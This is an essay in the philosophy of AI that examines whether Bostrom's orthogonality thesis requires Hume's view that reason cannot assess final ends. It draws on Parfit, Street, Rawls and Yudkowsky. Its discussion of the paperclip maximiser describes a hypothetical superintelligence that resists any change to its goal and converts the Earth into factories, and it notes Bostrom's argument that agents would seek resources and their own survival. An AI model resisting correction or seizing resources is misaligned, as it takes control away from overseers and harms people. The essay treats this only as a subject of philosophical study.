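# Does the orthogonality thesis require that reason cannot assess ends?

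## The orthogonality thesis and Hume's claim about ends

The orthogonality thesis is a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence about how an agent's intelligence relates to its ultimate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he proposed that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. If the thesis is true, nobody can infer from an agent's great intelligence alone that its goals are good, or even sensible.

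The thesis has drawn attention mainly because it is used in arguments that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A premise of those arguments is that a machine far more intelligent than any human might have bad goals. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), points out that if such a machine necessarily had good goals, there would be no need to fear harm from it. The thesis is also related to a much older dispute over whether people can use reason to judge what is worth wanting as well as how to get it. Many philosophers have held that they can. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, denied this, and some supporters and some opponents of the orthogonality thesis treat the thesis as Hume's view applied to machines.

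### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. The definition does not include moral sensitivity or good judgement about what matters. Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this skill. Armstrong uses an even less demanding definition in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013). He treats "intelligent" as a synonym for "efficient", so an agent is intelligent if it can achieve its goals in general situations, whatever goes on inside it.

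A final goal, or end, is what an agent pursues for its own sake. If someone saves money to buy a boat for fishing, and fishes for its own sake, fishing is the end and the money and boat are means. The thesis does not cover means, and the choice of means does depend on intelligence, since a better planner picks better ones. Bostrom argues that agents with very different ends would tend to seek many of the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Armstrong proposes an informal test in which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has ice cream among its goals. A machine could pass this test without feeling any desire.

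The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom described a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The 2012 paper adds machines that count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculate the digits of pi for ever. Bostrom does not imagine these machines as confused. In the 2003 paper he grants that, to the extent that reasoning can answer ethical questions, a superintelligence would answer them better than people do, but he still thinks its designers would have to set its goals.

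The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. Bostrom adds that a goal counts as an agent's own only if it is connected to how the agent makes decisions, and that this connection may also take processing power. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

Armstrong is blunter and calls the thesis, taken literally, false. One of his counterexamples is an agent whose goal is to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. (A Gödel statement is, roughly, a true sentence that a given reasoning system cannot itself prove, so the agent's goal changes whenever it becomes more intelligent.) Other counterexamples are agents that want to be much less efficient, or to impress people who want them to be much less efficient. He also excludes goals so complex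 that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to consult. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal of feasible complexity that does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He limits it to high intelligence because making an agent less capable is always possible. The restricted thesis still allows goals that nobody could achieve. For example, an agent could aim to disprove modus ponens, the rule that allows one to infer Q from P and "if P then Q". It would soon recognise that this requires proving classical logic inconsistent, and could start trying to do that.

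All of these exceptions concern storage, processing or stability. The philosophical dispute over the thesis is about whether some goals should also count as exceptions because they are foolish, worthless or wrong. The dispute is also about possibility. Bostrom claims that nearly any combination of intelligence and goal is logically possible, which can be true even if it is very hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine the goal its makers intend.

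### Two claims of Hume's

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume attacks the old view that reason and passion are in combat and that virtuous people let reason win. By "passion" he means what people now call emotions, feelings and desires. He defends two claims that later writers often treat as one.

One is the claim about motivation that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Hume argues for it by considering each kind of reasoning in turn. Demonstrative reasoning, as in mathematics, deals with relations between ideas and affects conduct only when it serves an existing purpose. A merchant adds up what he owes someone because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Reasoning about causes and effects comes closer to action, but it too depends on a desire or aversion. The prospect of pain or pleasure makes a person averse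 to a thing or drawn to it, and reasoning then traces what would bring it about. Someone who cares about neither the cause nor the effect has no interest in the connection between them. Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason supplies none. Here he writes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Philosophers now discuss a descendant of this claim, the Humean theory of motivation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) defines it as the view that motivation requires desires and that beliefs alone are not enough, and adds that scholars dispute whether Hume held it. One reason to doubt that he did is that, on his account, the belief that a pleasure is coming can produce a desire for it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Hume's Moral Philosophy*).

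Hume's other claim is about ends. A passion, he argues, does not represent anything. A person who is angry is simply in that state, and the anger no more refers to some further object than does being thirsty, or being more than five feet tall. To be contrary to reason, however, is to misrepresent, as a false idea misrepresents its object. A passion therefore cannot be contrary to reason. Hume lets people call a passion unreasonable in two cases only:

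- The passion rests on a belief that something exists which does not, as when someone fears an intruder and the house is empty.
- The person acting on the passion chooses means that will not achieve the end, through a mistake about causes and effects.

Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. If Hume longs for a fruit and someone convinces him that it tastes bad, his longing ceases without a struggle. Outside these cases, he holds that no preference is contrary to reason. It is not contrary to reason, he writes, to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness, or to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good to one's greater. The general claim behind these examples, which we can call the unassessability claim, is that no final goal is rationally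 better or worse than another.

The two claims are easy to confuse because Hume uses the argument about representation to confirm his claim about motivation. But the argument is of a different kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hume does not appeal to experience in it or mention forces or impulses, and that its main point is that passions have no content for reason to assess. A person could also accept either claim while rejecting the other. Someone might agree that it is irrational to prefer the world's destruction to a scratched finger, but think that seeing this would not move anybody who had no prior desire to be rational. Someone else might think that certain beliefs can move people without the help of a desire, yet deny that the ends these beliefs lead to are more rational than their opposites.

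The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gave the two doubts separate names, which Russell adopts in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. "Content scepticism" is the doubt that reason can determine our ends, and "motivational scepticism" is the doubt that reason can move us. Korsgaard argues that motivational scepticism has no force independent of content scepticism. If there are valid rational principles about ends, then people will be moved by them in so far as they are rational, and a person who remains unmoved has only shown a lapse of rationality. Russell answers that this does not explain what moves them, since someone might identify the correct principles of right and wrong and still ask how those principles are supposed to set a human body in motion. Both nonetheless assume that the doubt about motivation differs from the doubt about ends.

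Hume's claim that reason cannot assess ends is also narrower than it sounds. Millican (2023), in *Hume*, complains that readers commonly take the line about reason being the slave of the passions to mean that reason is wholly powerless, and so to imply moral scepticism or irrationalism. Hume thought that moral distinctions come from feelings of approval and disapproval, so on his view a man who would let the world perish to save his finger can be thoroughly vicious without being irrational. Interpreters disagree about whether Hume gave reason the task of choosing means or no practical authority at all, but on either reading he denies that reason can evaluate people's ends.

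### From Hume to machines

Bostrom compares his thesis with the Humean claim that belief cannot motivate without desire. He has in mind the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would come to hold certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, and that those beliefs would necessarily produce certain motives. If the Humean claim is true, the beliefs could not produce those motives on their own. Bostrom adds that his thesis draws support from the Humean theory of motivation without presupposing it, and he sketches several ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate. Whether the thesis requires that reason cannot assess ends is a separate question.

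The orthogonality thesis can seem to require that reason cannot assess ends. As an agent becomes more intelligent, its beliefs become more accurate and its plans improve. According to Hume, such improvements can remove a desire that rests on a false belief, or shift effort from means that fail to means that work. A paperclip maximiser might learn that one alloy is cheaper than another, or that its factory design is unsound. It could not learn that paperclips are a mistaken thing to want for their own sake, because on Hume's view no final goal is rationally better or worse than another. Its goal would therefore stay the same however much its reasoning improved.

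This inference has two small gaps. It covers only changes of goal that come about through reasoning. As an agent becomes more intelligent, its goals might also change for other reasons, such as a fault in the redesign. Hume also makes an exception for passions founded on false beliefs, so a machine whose one aim was to please a god that does not exist might lose that aim on discovering that there is no such god. The standard example of a machine that wants more paperclips is not open to that kind of correction, because paperclips exist and wanting more of them presupposes nothing false.

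Armstrong likens the orthogonality thesis to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but applied more narrowly and in thinner terms. A blog post published by Oxford University Press (2015) uses the label "Humeanism about superintelligence" for the view that superintelligent agents could have any desires, no matter how much they learned. Its author finds the view reasonable, given how varied artificial minds might be. For example, a program built to win chess games and one built to exploit stock markets do not seem bound to want the same things. The rival view, which the author associates with Immanuel Kant, is that rational agents would converge on shared ends. *David Chalmers’ “The Singularity”*, an online summary of a 2010 paper by Chalmers, presents the same choice. Values are independent of intelligence if Hume was right, but if Kant was right, people will be less able to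 constrain the values of the machines they build.

If the orthogonality thesis depends on Hume's claim that reason cannot assess ends, critics can challenge it by attacking that claim. Many people find it absurd that preferring the world's destruction to a scratched finger should be beyond rational criticism. If that preference is irrational, wanting to fill the universe with paperclips seems equally irrational. A critic can then argue that an agent vastly better at reasoning than any human would recognize this and stop. Bentham's Bulldog (2023) argues along these lines in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*. Dung reports a related argument from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon that a superintelligence should be able to reconsider whether its goals are sensible, since humans can.

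Bentham's Bulldog also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts a practical version of the thesis must stop believing that education and knowledge can make people morally better. This goes too far, because a person who already wants to do right can learn from education how to do it, and Hume never denied that knowledge directs existing desires. But the remark conveys what the critics think is at stake, which is whether understanding could ever improve what an agent wants.

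Some people defend the orthogonality thesis by appealing to Hume, and others attack it by arguing that Hume was wrong. Both assume that the thesis is undermined if reason can assess ends. Suppose Hume was wrong, and making paperclips for their own sake is an irrational end. Could an extremely intelligent agent still have it as its only end?

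## What it means for reason to assess an end

The claim that reason can assess ends has weaker and stronger versions, so Hume could be wrong about ends in more than one way. A critic may mean only that people's preferences should not be circular, or may mean that it is irrational to want paperclips for their own sake. A paperclip maximiser could have perfectly consistent preferences, so proving only that reason demands consistency would not show that its goal is irrational.

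### Four grades of assessment

The main views fall into four grades, and each allows more criticism of people's ends than the one before it.

Under Grade 1, reason can assess an end only if the end rests on a false belief or is pursued by ineffective means. This is Hume's view. He writes that the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" a passion that has neither fault.

Grade 2 adds consistency among ends. Podgorski, in *Rationality and Time Bias* (2024), gives the example of someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas, and bananas to apples. Whichever fruit this person has, they would rather have a different one. Preferring apples to oranges for no reason is different, because it does not conflict with anything else the person wants. Philosophers call demands for consistency "structural" requirements of rationality, and demands that a person have good reasons for their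 attitudes "substantive" requirements. Podgorski cites John Broome's *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013) as a defence of the view that rationality is a matter of coherence. Someone who accepts only structural requirements can still agree with Hume that nobody has a reason to want one thing rather than another for its own sake.

The test at Grade 3 is whether a person would keep an end after learning all the relevant facts and reflecting on them carefully. This goes further than removing false beliefs, because someone who longs to be famous may believe nothing false about fame, yet lose the longing after learning in detail how famous people live. Podgorski mentions Hubin as allowing rational criticism of desires that would not survive some kind of reflection or therapy. Michael Smith defends a more demanding version in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks people have reason to do what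 fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do. Those versions would have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and would have made their desires more coherent and unified. Smith also thinks fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. Without that claim, the verdict on an end depends on who has it, since a longing for fame might survive reflection in one person and disappear in another.

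On the grade 4 view, reason can assess the content of an end and find it defective, even if the person who has it is well informed, consistent and reflective. The British philosopher Derek Parfit is the best-known recent defender of this view. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell describes objectivity in ethics and practical rationality as Parfit's central concern. Parfit argued against "subjectivists", who think that people's reasons come from what they want. Some other philosophers try to derive standards for ends from the nature of agency.

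Philosophers also distinguish a "thin" conception of rationality, which covers beliefs, means and consistency, from a "thick" one, which also judges what people want. A blog post, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), illustrates the difference with a person who badly wants to count every blade of grass in the world. Philosophers sometimes call such a person irrational, whereas economists, who generally use a thin conception, ask only whether he orders his motives logically and acts on them. The post places Bostrom's notion of intelligence close to the economists' notion of rationality, plus great skill at getting what one wants, which presumably includes the ability to form reasonably true beliefs. Bostrom gives Parfit's claim that certain basic preferences are irrational as an example of a "normatively thicker" use of "rationality", and he takes no stand on whether Parfit is right.

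### Three unusual agents

The differences between the grades are easier to see in particular cases. One case is the paperclip maximiser.

Another comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, though he is intelligent enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls uses him to test a definition on which a person's good depends on the plan of life they would choose with full information and after careful thought. He first considers whether the man might be neurotic. But if the man by nature enjoys only counting grass, and nobody can change this, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for him would centre on it.

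The last case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A hedonist cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and cares equally about every day except future Tuesdays, whose pains and pleasures do not matter to him. Once a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anyone does. When he plans ahead, he therefore prefers "great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day". Parfit stipulates that no false beliefs explain this preference. The man knows that the operation he has booked for Tuesday will hurt more than the one he could have had on Wednesday, that he himself will feel the pain, and that the days of the week are a human convention.

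| | Grade 1: beliefs and means | Grade 2: consistency | Grade 3: information and reflection | Grade 4: content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | No fault | No fault | No fault, unless all fully rational agents converge on other ends | Defective |
| Grass-counter | No fault | No fault | No fault, if his wish would survive therapy | Disputed, because he enjoys counting |
| Future-Tuesday hedonist | No fault | No fault at any one time, but his preferences conflict across the week | No fault, unless vividly imagining the pain would end his indifference | Defective |

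The maximiser's goal survives reflection partly because the maximiser has no other final goal to compare with paperclips. When people give up an ambition after thinking about it, it is often because the ambition was damaging something else they care about, such as their friendships. More information would only help the maximiser make more paperclips. If Smith is right that fully rational agents converge, however, its goal would presumably not survive, since there is no reason to expect them to converge on paperclips.

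The grass-counter's end is harder to judge by its content than the maximiser's. Podgorski points out that people who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla usually do so because they like the taste more, and that this difference in liking is a good reason for the preference. Rawls's man enjoys counting grass, so a philosopher who assesses content could say that he has a reason to do it, even if it is sad that he enjoys nothing else. The same defence cannot be made for a man who wants to count every blade of grass in the world but gets no pleasure from it, or for a paperclip maximiser that enjoys nothing.

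The hedonist's preferences are consistent whenever he makes a plan, but they change when Tuesday begins. Suppose that on Monday he chooses a very painful operation on Tuesday over a mild one on Wednesday. On Tuesday morning he will want to cancel it. Because he is also indifferent to next Tuesday, he would gladly postpone it for a week, however much worse it became. He could do the same every Tuesday and accept a more painful operation each time. Philosophers can criticise him for this without saying whether Tuesdays matter if they think reason demands consistency over time, but not if they think it demands consistency only at each moment.

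### Parfit's argument about future Tuesdays

Parfit criticises the hedonist for preferring agony to mild pain only because the agony will come on a Tuesday. The day is no reason to prefer the agony, and it is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason. Parfit adds that the man cares less about the agony because of a property that is "purely positional, and which draws an arbitrary line".

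This argument does not assume that people must always pursue their self-interest. *Parfit's P* explains that Parfit rejected the Self-interest Theory of rationality, which he thought most people had believed for more than two thousand years. He preferred the Critical Present-aim Theory, which starts from what a person wants now but lets reason reject some of those aims. Appealing to self-interest would not help much anyway. Podgorski notes that a rule requiring everyone to prefer whatever is in their interest would condemn people who care about others. A weaker rule, that everyone must care about their own interest to some degree, would allow someone to care about avoiding certain days as well.

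Podgorski examines the charge of arbitrariness with a simpler case. Parfit's hedonist treats Tuesdays differently from other days, and he also treats future Tuesdays differently from past and present ones. Either difference might be what makes him seem irrational. Podgorski therefore imagines Garfield, who dislikes pain on Mondays more than equal pain on any other day, whether the Monday is past, present or future. Garfield would rather have an operation without anaesthetic next Tuesday than with anaesthetic next Monday. He is relieved to learn that a childhood accident he had forgotten happened on a Tuesday. The argument against him, which Podgorski adapts from the philosopher Meghan Sullivan, has three premises:

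1. At any given time, a rational agent's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. The day on which an experience happens is an arbitrary difference.
3. Garfield's preferences depend on the day on which an experience happens.

It follows that Garfield is irrational. "Arbitrary" here means that the difference gives no reason to prefer one thing to the other. Podgorski's objection is not merely that the day is external to the pain. Parents care more about a pain because it is their child's, which is also an external fact, and few people would call them irrational.

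Followers of Hume reject premise 1, since they think there are no reasons for preferences of this kind. Sullivan treats the premise as a basic requirement of consistency, which even many Humeans would accept. Podgorski seems right to disagree. Garfield's preferences do not conflict with one another, so the objection to them must be that they lack justification, and requiring justification is a substantive demand.

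Premise 2 can also be challenged. Many philosophers think it is good for people to get what they want. If so, pain on a Tuesday is in one way better for Garfield than pain on a Monday, because he gets the timing he wants, and this gives him a reason for his preference. Philosophers often restrict this view to desires about one's own life, or to desires that a fully informed person would have, but Garfield's preference can meet these conditions too. It seems circular for a preference to create the reason that justifies it, but Podgorski replies that Garfield might begin with an arbitrary preference and later keep it because satisfying it is good for him.

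The argument therefore works best for people who already think that desires should correspond to what is valuable, and that value does not depend on what people desire. That is close to assuming grade 4. The strong impression that the hedonist's preference is irrational remains, and Podgorski suggests that such direct judgements may be the best evidence available in these disputes. A follower of Hume has to explain why the impression is misleading.

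### Street's reply

Sharon Street tries to give such an explanation in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising her paper, Street thinks the example can describe two quite different people.

Parfit's hedonist cares about pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives, so his preferences change at midnight and his earlier and later selves conflict. On Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer agony in order to spare his later selves a smaller pain. On Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. It is almost as if a new person takes over his body once a week, so his behaviour may seem wrong partly because one person appears to be harming another.

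Alternatively, the man may be indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy and thinks he seems much less irrational once people imagine him in detail. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, as a Buddhist monk might when walking on hot coals. He feels the pain but remains calm, so he does not suffer from it in the ordinary way. It therefore makes sense for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays.

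The blog post objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one day that he no longer minded his pain, and conclude that it must be Tuesday. His preference may therefore depend on this change in how pain affects him rather than on the date. To test indifference to Tuesdays, the pain has to feel the same every day. The post therefore gives him a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. On Tuesday the machine would give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it was Wednesday. On Wednesday it would give him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, but if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

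This is a good objection to using Indy to make Parfit's case seem less strange. It does not show that choosing Tuesday is irrational, because it relies on the same intuitive judgement Parfit relied on. Street could accept that a person who makes this choice is very strange and still deny that he has made a mistake. Her subtitle mentions "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are bizarre but fit together perfectly, and Podgorski cites her paper as a defence of the permissive view of desire. So the disagreement is about whether there is anything for such a person to be wrong about.

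### Having no verdict and giving permission

Hume says that reason can neither justify nor condemn a passion, which differs from the common summary that reason permits every end. The rules of chess permit a player to move a bishop diagonally, but they neither permit nor forbid disliking the colour of the board, because they do not cover likes and dislikes. Similarly, if reason cannot assess ends, the paperclip maximiser's goal has not passed a rational test, because no such test exists.

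Another possible view is that reason does assess ends but permits many of them. Podgorski describes such a view from Lowry and Peterson, who think that some grounds for a desire are rationally neutral. These grounds count neither for nor against the desire, and a person who has the desire on those grounds is not being irrational. Podgorski compares this with morality, where an action is permissible by default if there are no moral reasons for or against it.

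There might be better reasons for wanting to cure a disease than for wanting to collect stamps, even if both ends are rationally permissible. Someone could hold that reason permits every end but supports some more strongly than others. That person would reject the claim that reason cannot assess ends, without thinking that any end is irrational.

### Being irrational and failing to heed reasons

A person can also fail to act on a strong reason without being irrational. Parfit (2001) distinguishes what people have most reason to want and do from what it is most rational for them to want and do. Reasons depend on the facts, whereas the rationality of desires and acts depends on beliefs. Suppose a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he only thinks he has a reason to. Conversely, someone may have a strong reason to take a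 dangerous treatment because it would save their life, but if they do not know this, it would be irrational for them to take it.

Parfit adds that the two questions have the same answer when people know the relevant facts. The hedonist knows everything relevant about the operation, its pain and the calendar, so if he has no reason to prefer the worse pain, Parfit can conclude that preferring it is irrational.

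T. M. Scanlon would describe the hedonist differently. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) he uses "irrational" mainly for people whose attitudes do not fit their own judgements about reasons. A smoker who judges that she has decisive reason to stop but does not intend to is irrational in this sense, while a smoker who does not see the reason is mistaken but not irrational. If the hedonist sincerely judged that pain on a future Tuesday gave him no reason to avoid it, he would be ignoring a very good reason without being irrational. Broome's coherence view also separates irrationality from mistakes about reasons, since on that view a person is irrational only if their attitudes fail to fit together. Podgorski cites Benjamin Kiesewetter for the opposing view that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons.

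Philosophers also disagree about whether a reasonable but false belief about reasons can make a preference rational. It can be rational to drink poison if one reasonably believes that it is water. Some philosophers would likewise call Garfield's preference rational if he reasonably believed that pain matters more on Mondays. Others think that a mistake about what matters cannot excuse a preference the way a mistake about a drink can, or that such a mistake is never reasonable.

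These disagreements affect how a critic of the orthogonality thesis should state the objection. The critic may say that a paperclip maximiser is irrational, or only that there is no good reason to want paperclips for their own sake. The second claim still assesses the end. Although Scanlon uses the word "irrational" much more sparingly than Parfit, he belongs with him in grade 4 because he thinks people can be wrong about what they have reason to want.

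### Rational and moral assessment

On Hume's view, people can be vicious without being irrational. Conversely, a person may have an irrational end that is not morally wrong. If Parfit is right, the hedonist should care about his own agony on every day of the week, but he may be harming nobody except himself. Street's description of a man whose selves are at war complicates this, because it could be morally objectionable for his Monday self to impose agony on his Tuesday self against that self's will. But most people who think the hedonist is irrational think he is being foolish rather than immoral.

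Indifference to one's own future agony might therefore be irrational even if indifference to morality is not. Someone who plans carefully to avoid his own pain on every day of the week, but does not care about anyone else's, does not make the hedonist's mistake. To show that he is also irrational, a philosopher would need a further argument that other people's pain gives him reasons and that he is irrational if he ignores them. Parfit's example also does not show that the paperclip maximiser's goal is defective. Even if everyone who can suffer has a reason to avoid future suffering, a machine that cannot suffer has no future agony to ignore. If its goal is defective, that must be because paperclips are not worth wanting for their own sake, or because the goal ignores other things worth caring about.

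### Which grades deny the unassessability claim

Under Grade 1, reason can find fault only with beliefs and choices of means, so no final goal is rationally better or worse than another, as the unassessability claim states.

Grade 2 is compatible with it too. Someone whose preferences run from apples to oranges to bananas and back to apples has to change one of them, but consistency does not determine which one. A person could restore order by putting any of the fruits first. The demand for consistency criticises combinations of ends, and it does not rank one end above another. (A goal that contradicts itself might be an exception, since it could be inconsistent without any help from the agent's other goals.)

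Only some versions of Grade 3 contradict the unassessability claim. If the result of reflection depends on the person, the same end may be defective in one agent but not in another, and no end is better or worse in itself. Rawls's man can count grass without any rational defect if he would still choose to do so after careful thought. But if Smith is right that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires, reason can assess ends themselves through reflection, and the unassessability claim is false.

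Grade 4 contradicts the claim outright. On this view, some things are worth wanting for their own sake, others are not, and an agent can be wrong about which. Only grade 4, or a version of grade 3 that includes convergence, can support the charge that the paperclip maximiser's goal is rationally defective.

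## Permitted combinations and possible combinations

If the philosophers in grade 4 are right that it is irrational to want paperclips for their own sake, then an agent should not want them for their own sake. But the orthogonality thesis is about what an agent could want, and a person can have irrational wants.

A combination of an intelligence level and a final goal is permitted if it breaks no requirement of reason, and possible if some agent could have it. The claim that reason cannot assess ends bears on which combinations are permitted, while the orthogonality thesis is about which are possible. Two simple models show that either claim can be true when the other is false.

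### Two models

Each model has three levels of intelligence and four final goals, which makes twelve combinations. In both models, even an agent at the lowest level has enough memory to hold any of the four goals, so the exception for very simple systems does not apply.

In Model A, reason condemns making paperclips and counting sand as final goals, but agents at every level can have them.

| Model A | Relieve suffering | Prove theorems | Make paperclips | Count sand |
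|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, forbidden | possible, forbidden |
| Human | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, forbidden | possible, forbidden |
| Low | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, forbidden | possible, forbidden |

All twelve combinations are possible, so the orthogonality thesis is true. The claim that reason cannot assess ends is false, because two of the goals are contrary to reason. A superhuman paperclip maximiser in this model is irrational but possible.

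In Model B, nothing is contrary to reason, but a law of nature prevents superhuman agents from having any final goal except making paperclips. Perhaps some physical process always erases the other three goals once a mind becomes complex enough.

| Model B | Relieve suffering | Prove theorems | Make paperclips | Count sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | impossible, permitted | impossible, permitted | possible, permitted | impossible, permitted |
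| Human | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, permitted |
| Low | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, permitted | possible, permitted |

Nine combinations remain possible. The orthogonality thesis is false, because a superhuman agent can have only one of the four goals, which is far from "more or less any". But the claim that reason cannot assess ends is still true. The law of nature does not make paperclips a better goal than the relief of suffering, just as humans' inability to breathe under water does not make it unreasonable to wish to do so.

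The two claims can also be true together, as many followers of Hume believe, or false together, as many critics of the thesis believe. Neither claim therefore entails the other or rules it out.

Some critics would say that Model A is incoherent. They may think that anyone who really understands a requirement of reason must obey it, which would make a superhuman agent with a forbidden goal impossible. But this claim about understanding and motivation does not follow from the claim that reason condemns a goal, so it needs its own defence.

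Model B does not yet refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about logical possibility, because a law of nature cannot make anything logically impossible. Superhuman agents that relieve suffering might exist under different laws. Model B refutes only a claim about agents that could exist under the actual laws, which is closer to Armstrong's claim about agents that could exist in our world. To refute Bostrom's version, one could replace the law with a hypothetical mathematical theorem that no program can be superhumanly intelligent and also have any of the three excluded goals. The theorem would hold under any laws of nature, and it would still not be a criticism of anyone who wants to relieve suffering.

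Something like Model B might even be true. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, reports a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A powerful AI system that retrains itself has to make sure that its goal survives the retraining. Perhaps it can supervise this properly only if the goal is about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal. The most capable systems then could not stably pursue many goals about the outside world, which might include being good to humans. Christiano does not think this is the most likely outcome, but he gives it a significant probability. If the suggestion were correct, the orthogonality thesis would be in doubt even though nobody had found anything irrational in being good to humans.

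Dung's account allows for this kind of failure. He thinks that to undermine the thesis, a critic must show that an agent could not have, or could not acquire, some problem-solving skills unless it had particular final goals. A critic could try to show this by studying learning and computation, without asking which goals are worth having.

### How a norm differs from a law of nature

Model A is coherent because an agent can breach a norm. In *The Error Condition*, Fix illustrates the difference between norms and descriptive laws with two examples. If fruit falls faster than a supposed law of gravity allows, physicists have to correct the law, but if someone drives on the left along Route 66, the driver has broken American traffic law and the law stays the same.

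The statement "no superintelligent agent makes paperclips for their own sake" could describe which agents can exist or express a requirement of reason. A single superintelligent paperclip maximiser would prove the description false, but it would only violate the requirement, which could still be sound.

Some philosophers hold that a principle is a norm only if someone can violate it, but they disagree about who must be able to. Fix quotes Korsgaard's remark that imperatives are for beings who may or may not follow them, which suggests that every agent bound by a norm must be able to violate it. Fix reports that Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, rejects this condition because it would rule out a perfectly rational agent, one who always acts correctly. Lavin prefers a weaker condition, on which a norm can bind an agent who never violates it, provided that some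 possible agent could.

Fix and Lavin discuss norms for action, but the same question arises for norms about ends. Suppose reason forbids every agent, however intelligent, to want paperclips for their own sake. If every agent bound by a norm must be able to breach it, a superintelligent agent must be able to want this. On Lavin's weaker condition, a critic can say that the norm binds superintelligent agents even though none of them could breach it, as long as some less intelligent agent could. But the critic still has to explain why superintelligent agents always comply, because the norm alone does not make them.

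### Minds that ignore sound arguments

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that for any argument, however convincing, some possible mind would not accept it, because a mind is a physical system. If an argument causes a transistor in one mind to output +3 volts, which registers assent, an engineer could build an almost identical mind with an extra mechanism that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. Yudkowsky concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. This would apply even to mathematical proofs, though few people think that mathematical truth is a matter of taste.

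This is as true of proofs as of moral arguments. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts P and "if P then Q", but does not infer Q. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, that if both of these are true then Q must be true. The Tortoise accepts it and still does not infer Q. Achilles can go on adding premises forever, because the Tortoise lacks a habit of inference, and no premise can supply one. Modus ponens is still valid, just as there are infinitely many prime numbers even if some possible mind reads the proof and is not persuaded.

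The same holds for arguments about ends. If a superintelligent agent read a sound argument against making paperclips and carried on making them, the argument would still be sound. The orthogonality thesis therefore does not support Hume's claim that reason cannot assess ends. Someone who believes paperclip maximisers are possible can also believe that such agents are wrong about what is worth doing, or have missed something important.

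The comparison gives less support to the thesis itself, because the Tortoise is not a good reasoner, and a mind that never used modus ponens would be hopeless at planning. Arbital considers the objection that the usual arguments for orthogonality would equally prove that there are minds that think 2 + 2 = 5. Such minds are presumably possible, but they might be weak or have other defects, and a critic can say the same about minds that want only paperclips.

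Yudkowsky also appeals to the number of possible minds. A claim about all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has a certain property has as many chances to be true. But the number of minds is irrelevant if the property is impossible. Nobody will find a four-sided triangle by examining more triangles, and if great intelligence excluded wanting only paperclips, no mind would combine the two, however many minds there were. Arbital accepts that this argument should persuade someone who already doubts the thesis of, at most, an "ultraweak" version of it. The comparison with mathematics shows that a mind can fail to heed a good argument. Whether a highly intelligent mind can do so when the argument is about ends depends on whether judging ends is more like arithmetic, which any competent planner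 needs, or more like a subject that a planner can ignore.

### A claim about possible designs

Arbital calls the orthogonality thesis "a descriptive statement about reality, not a normative assertion". The thesis is that some possible agent designs make paperclips. This is not an argument for paperclips or against human lives, and it does not imply that moral relativism is true or that any engineer would want to build such an agent.

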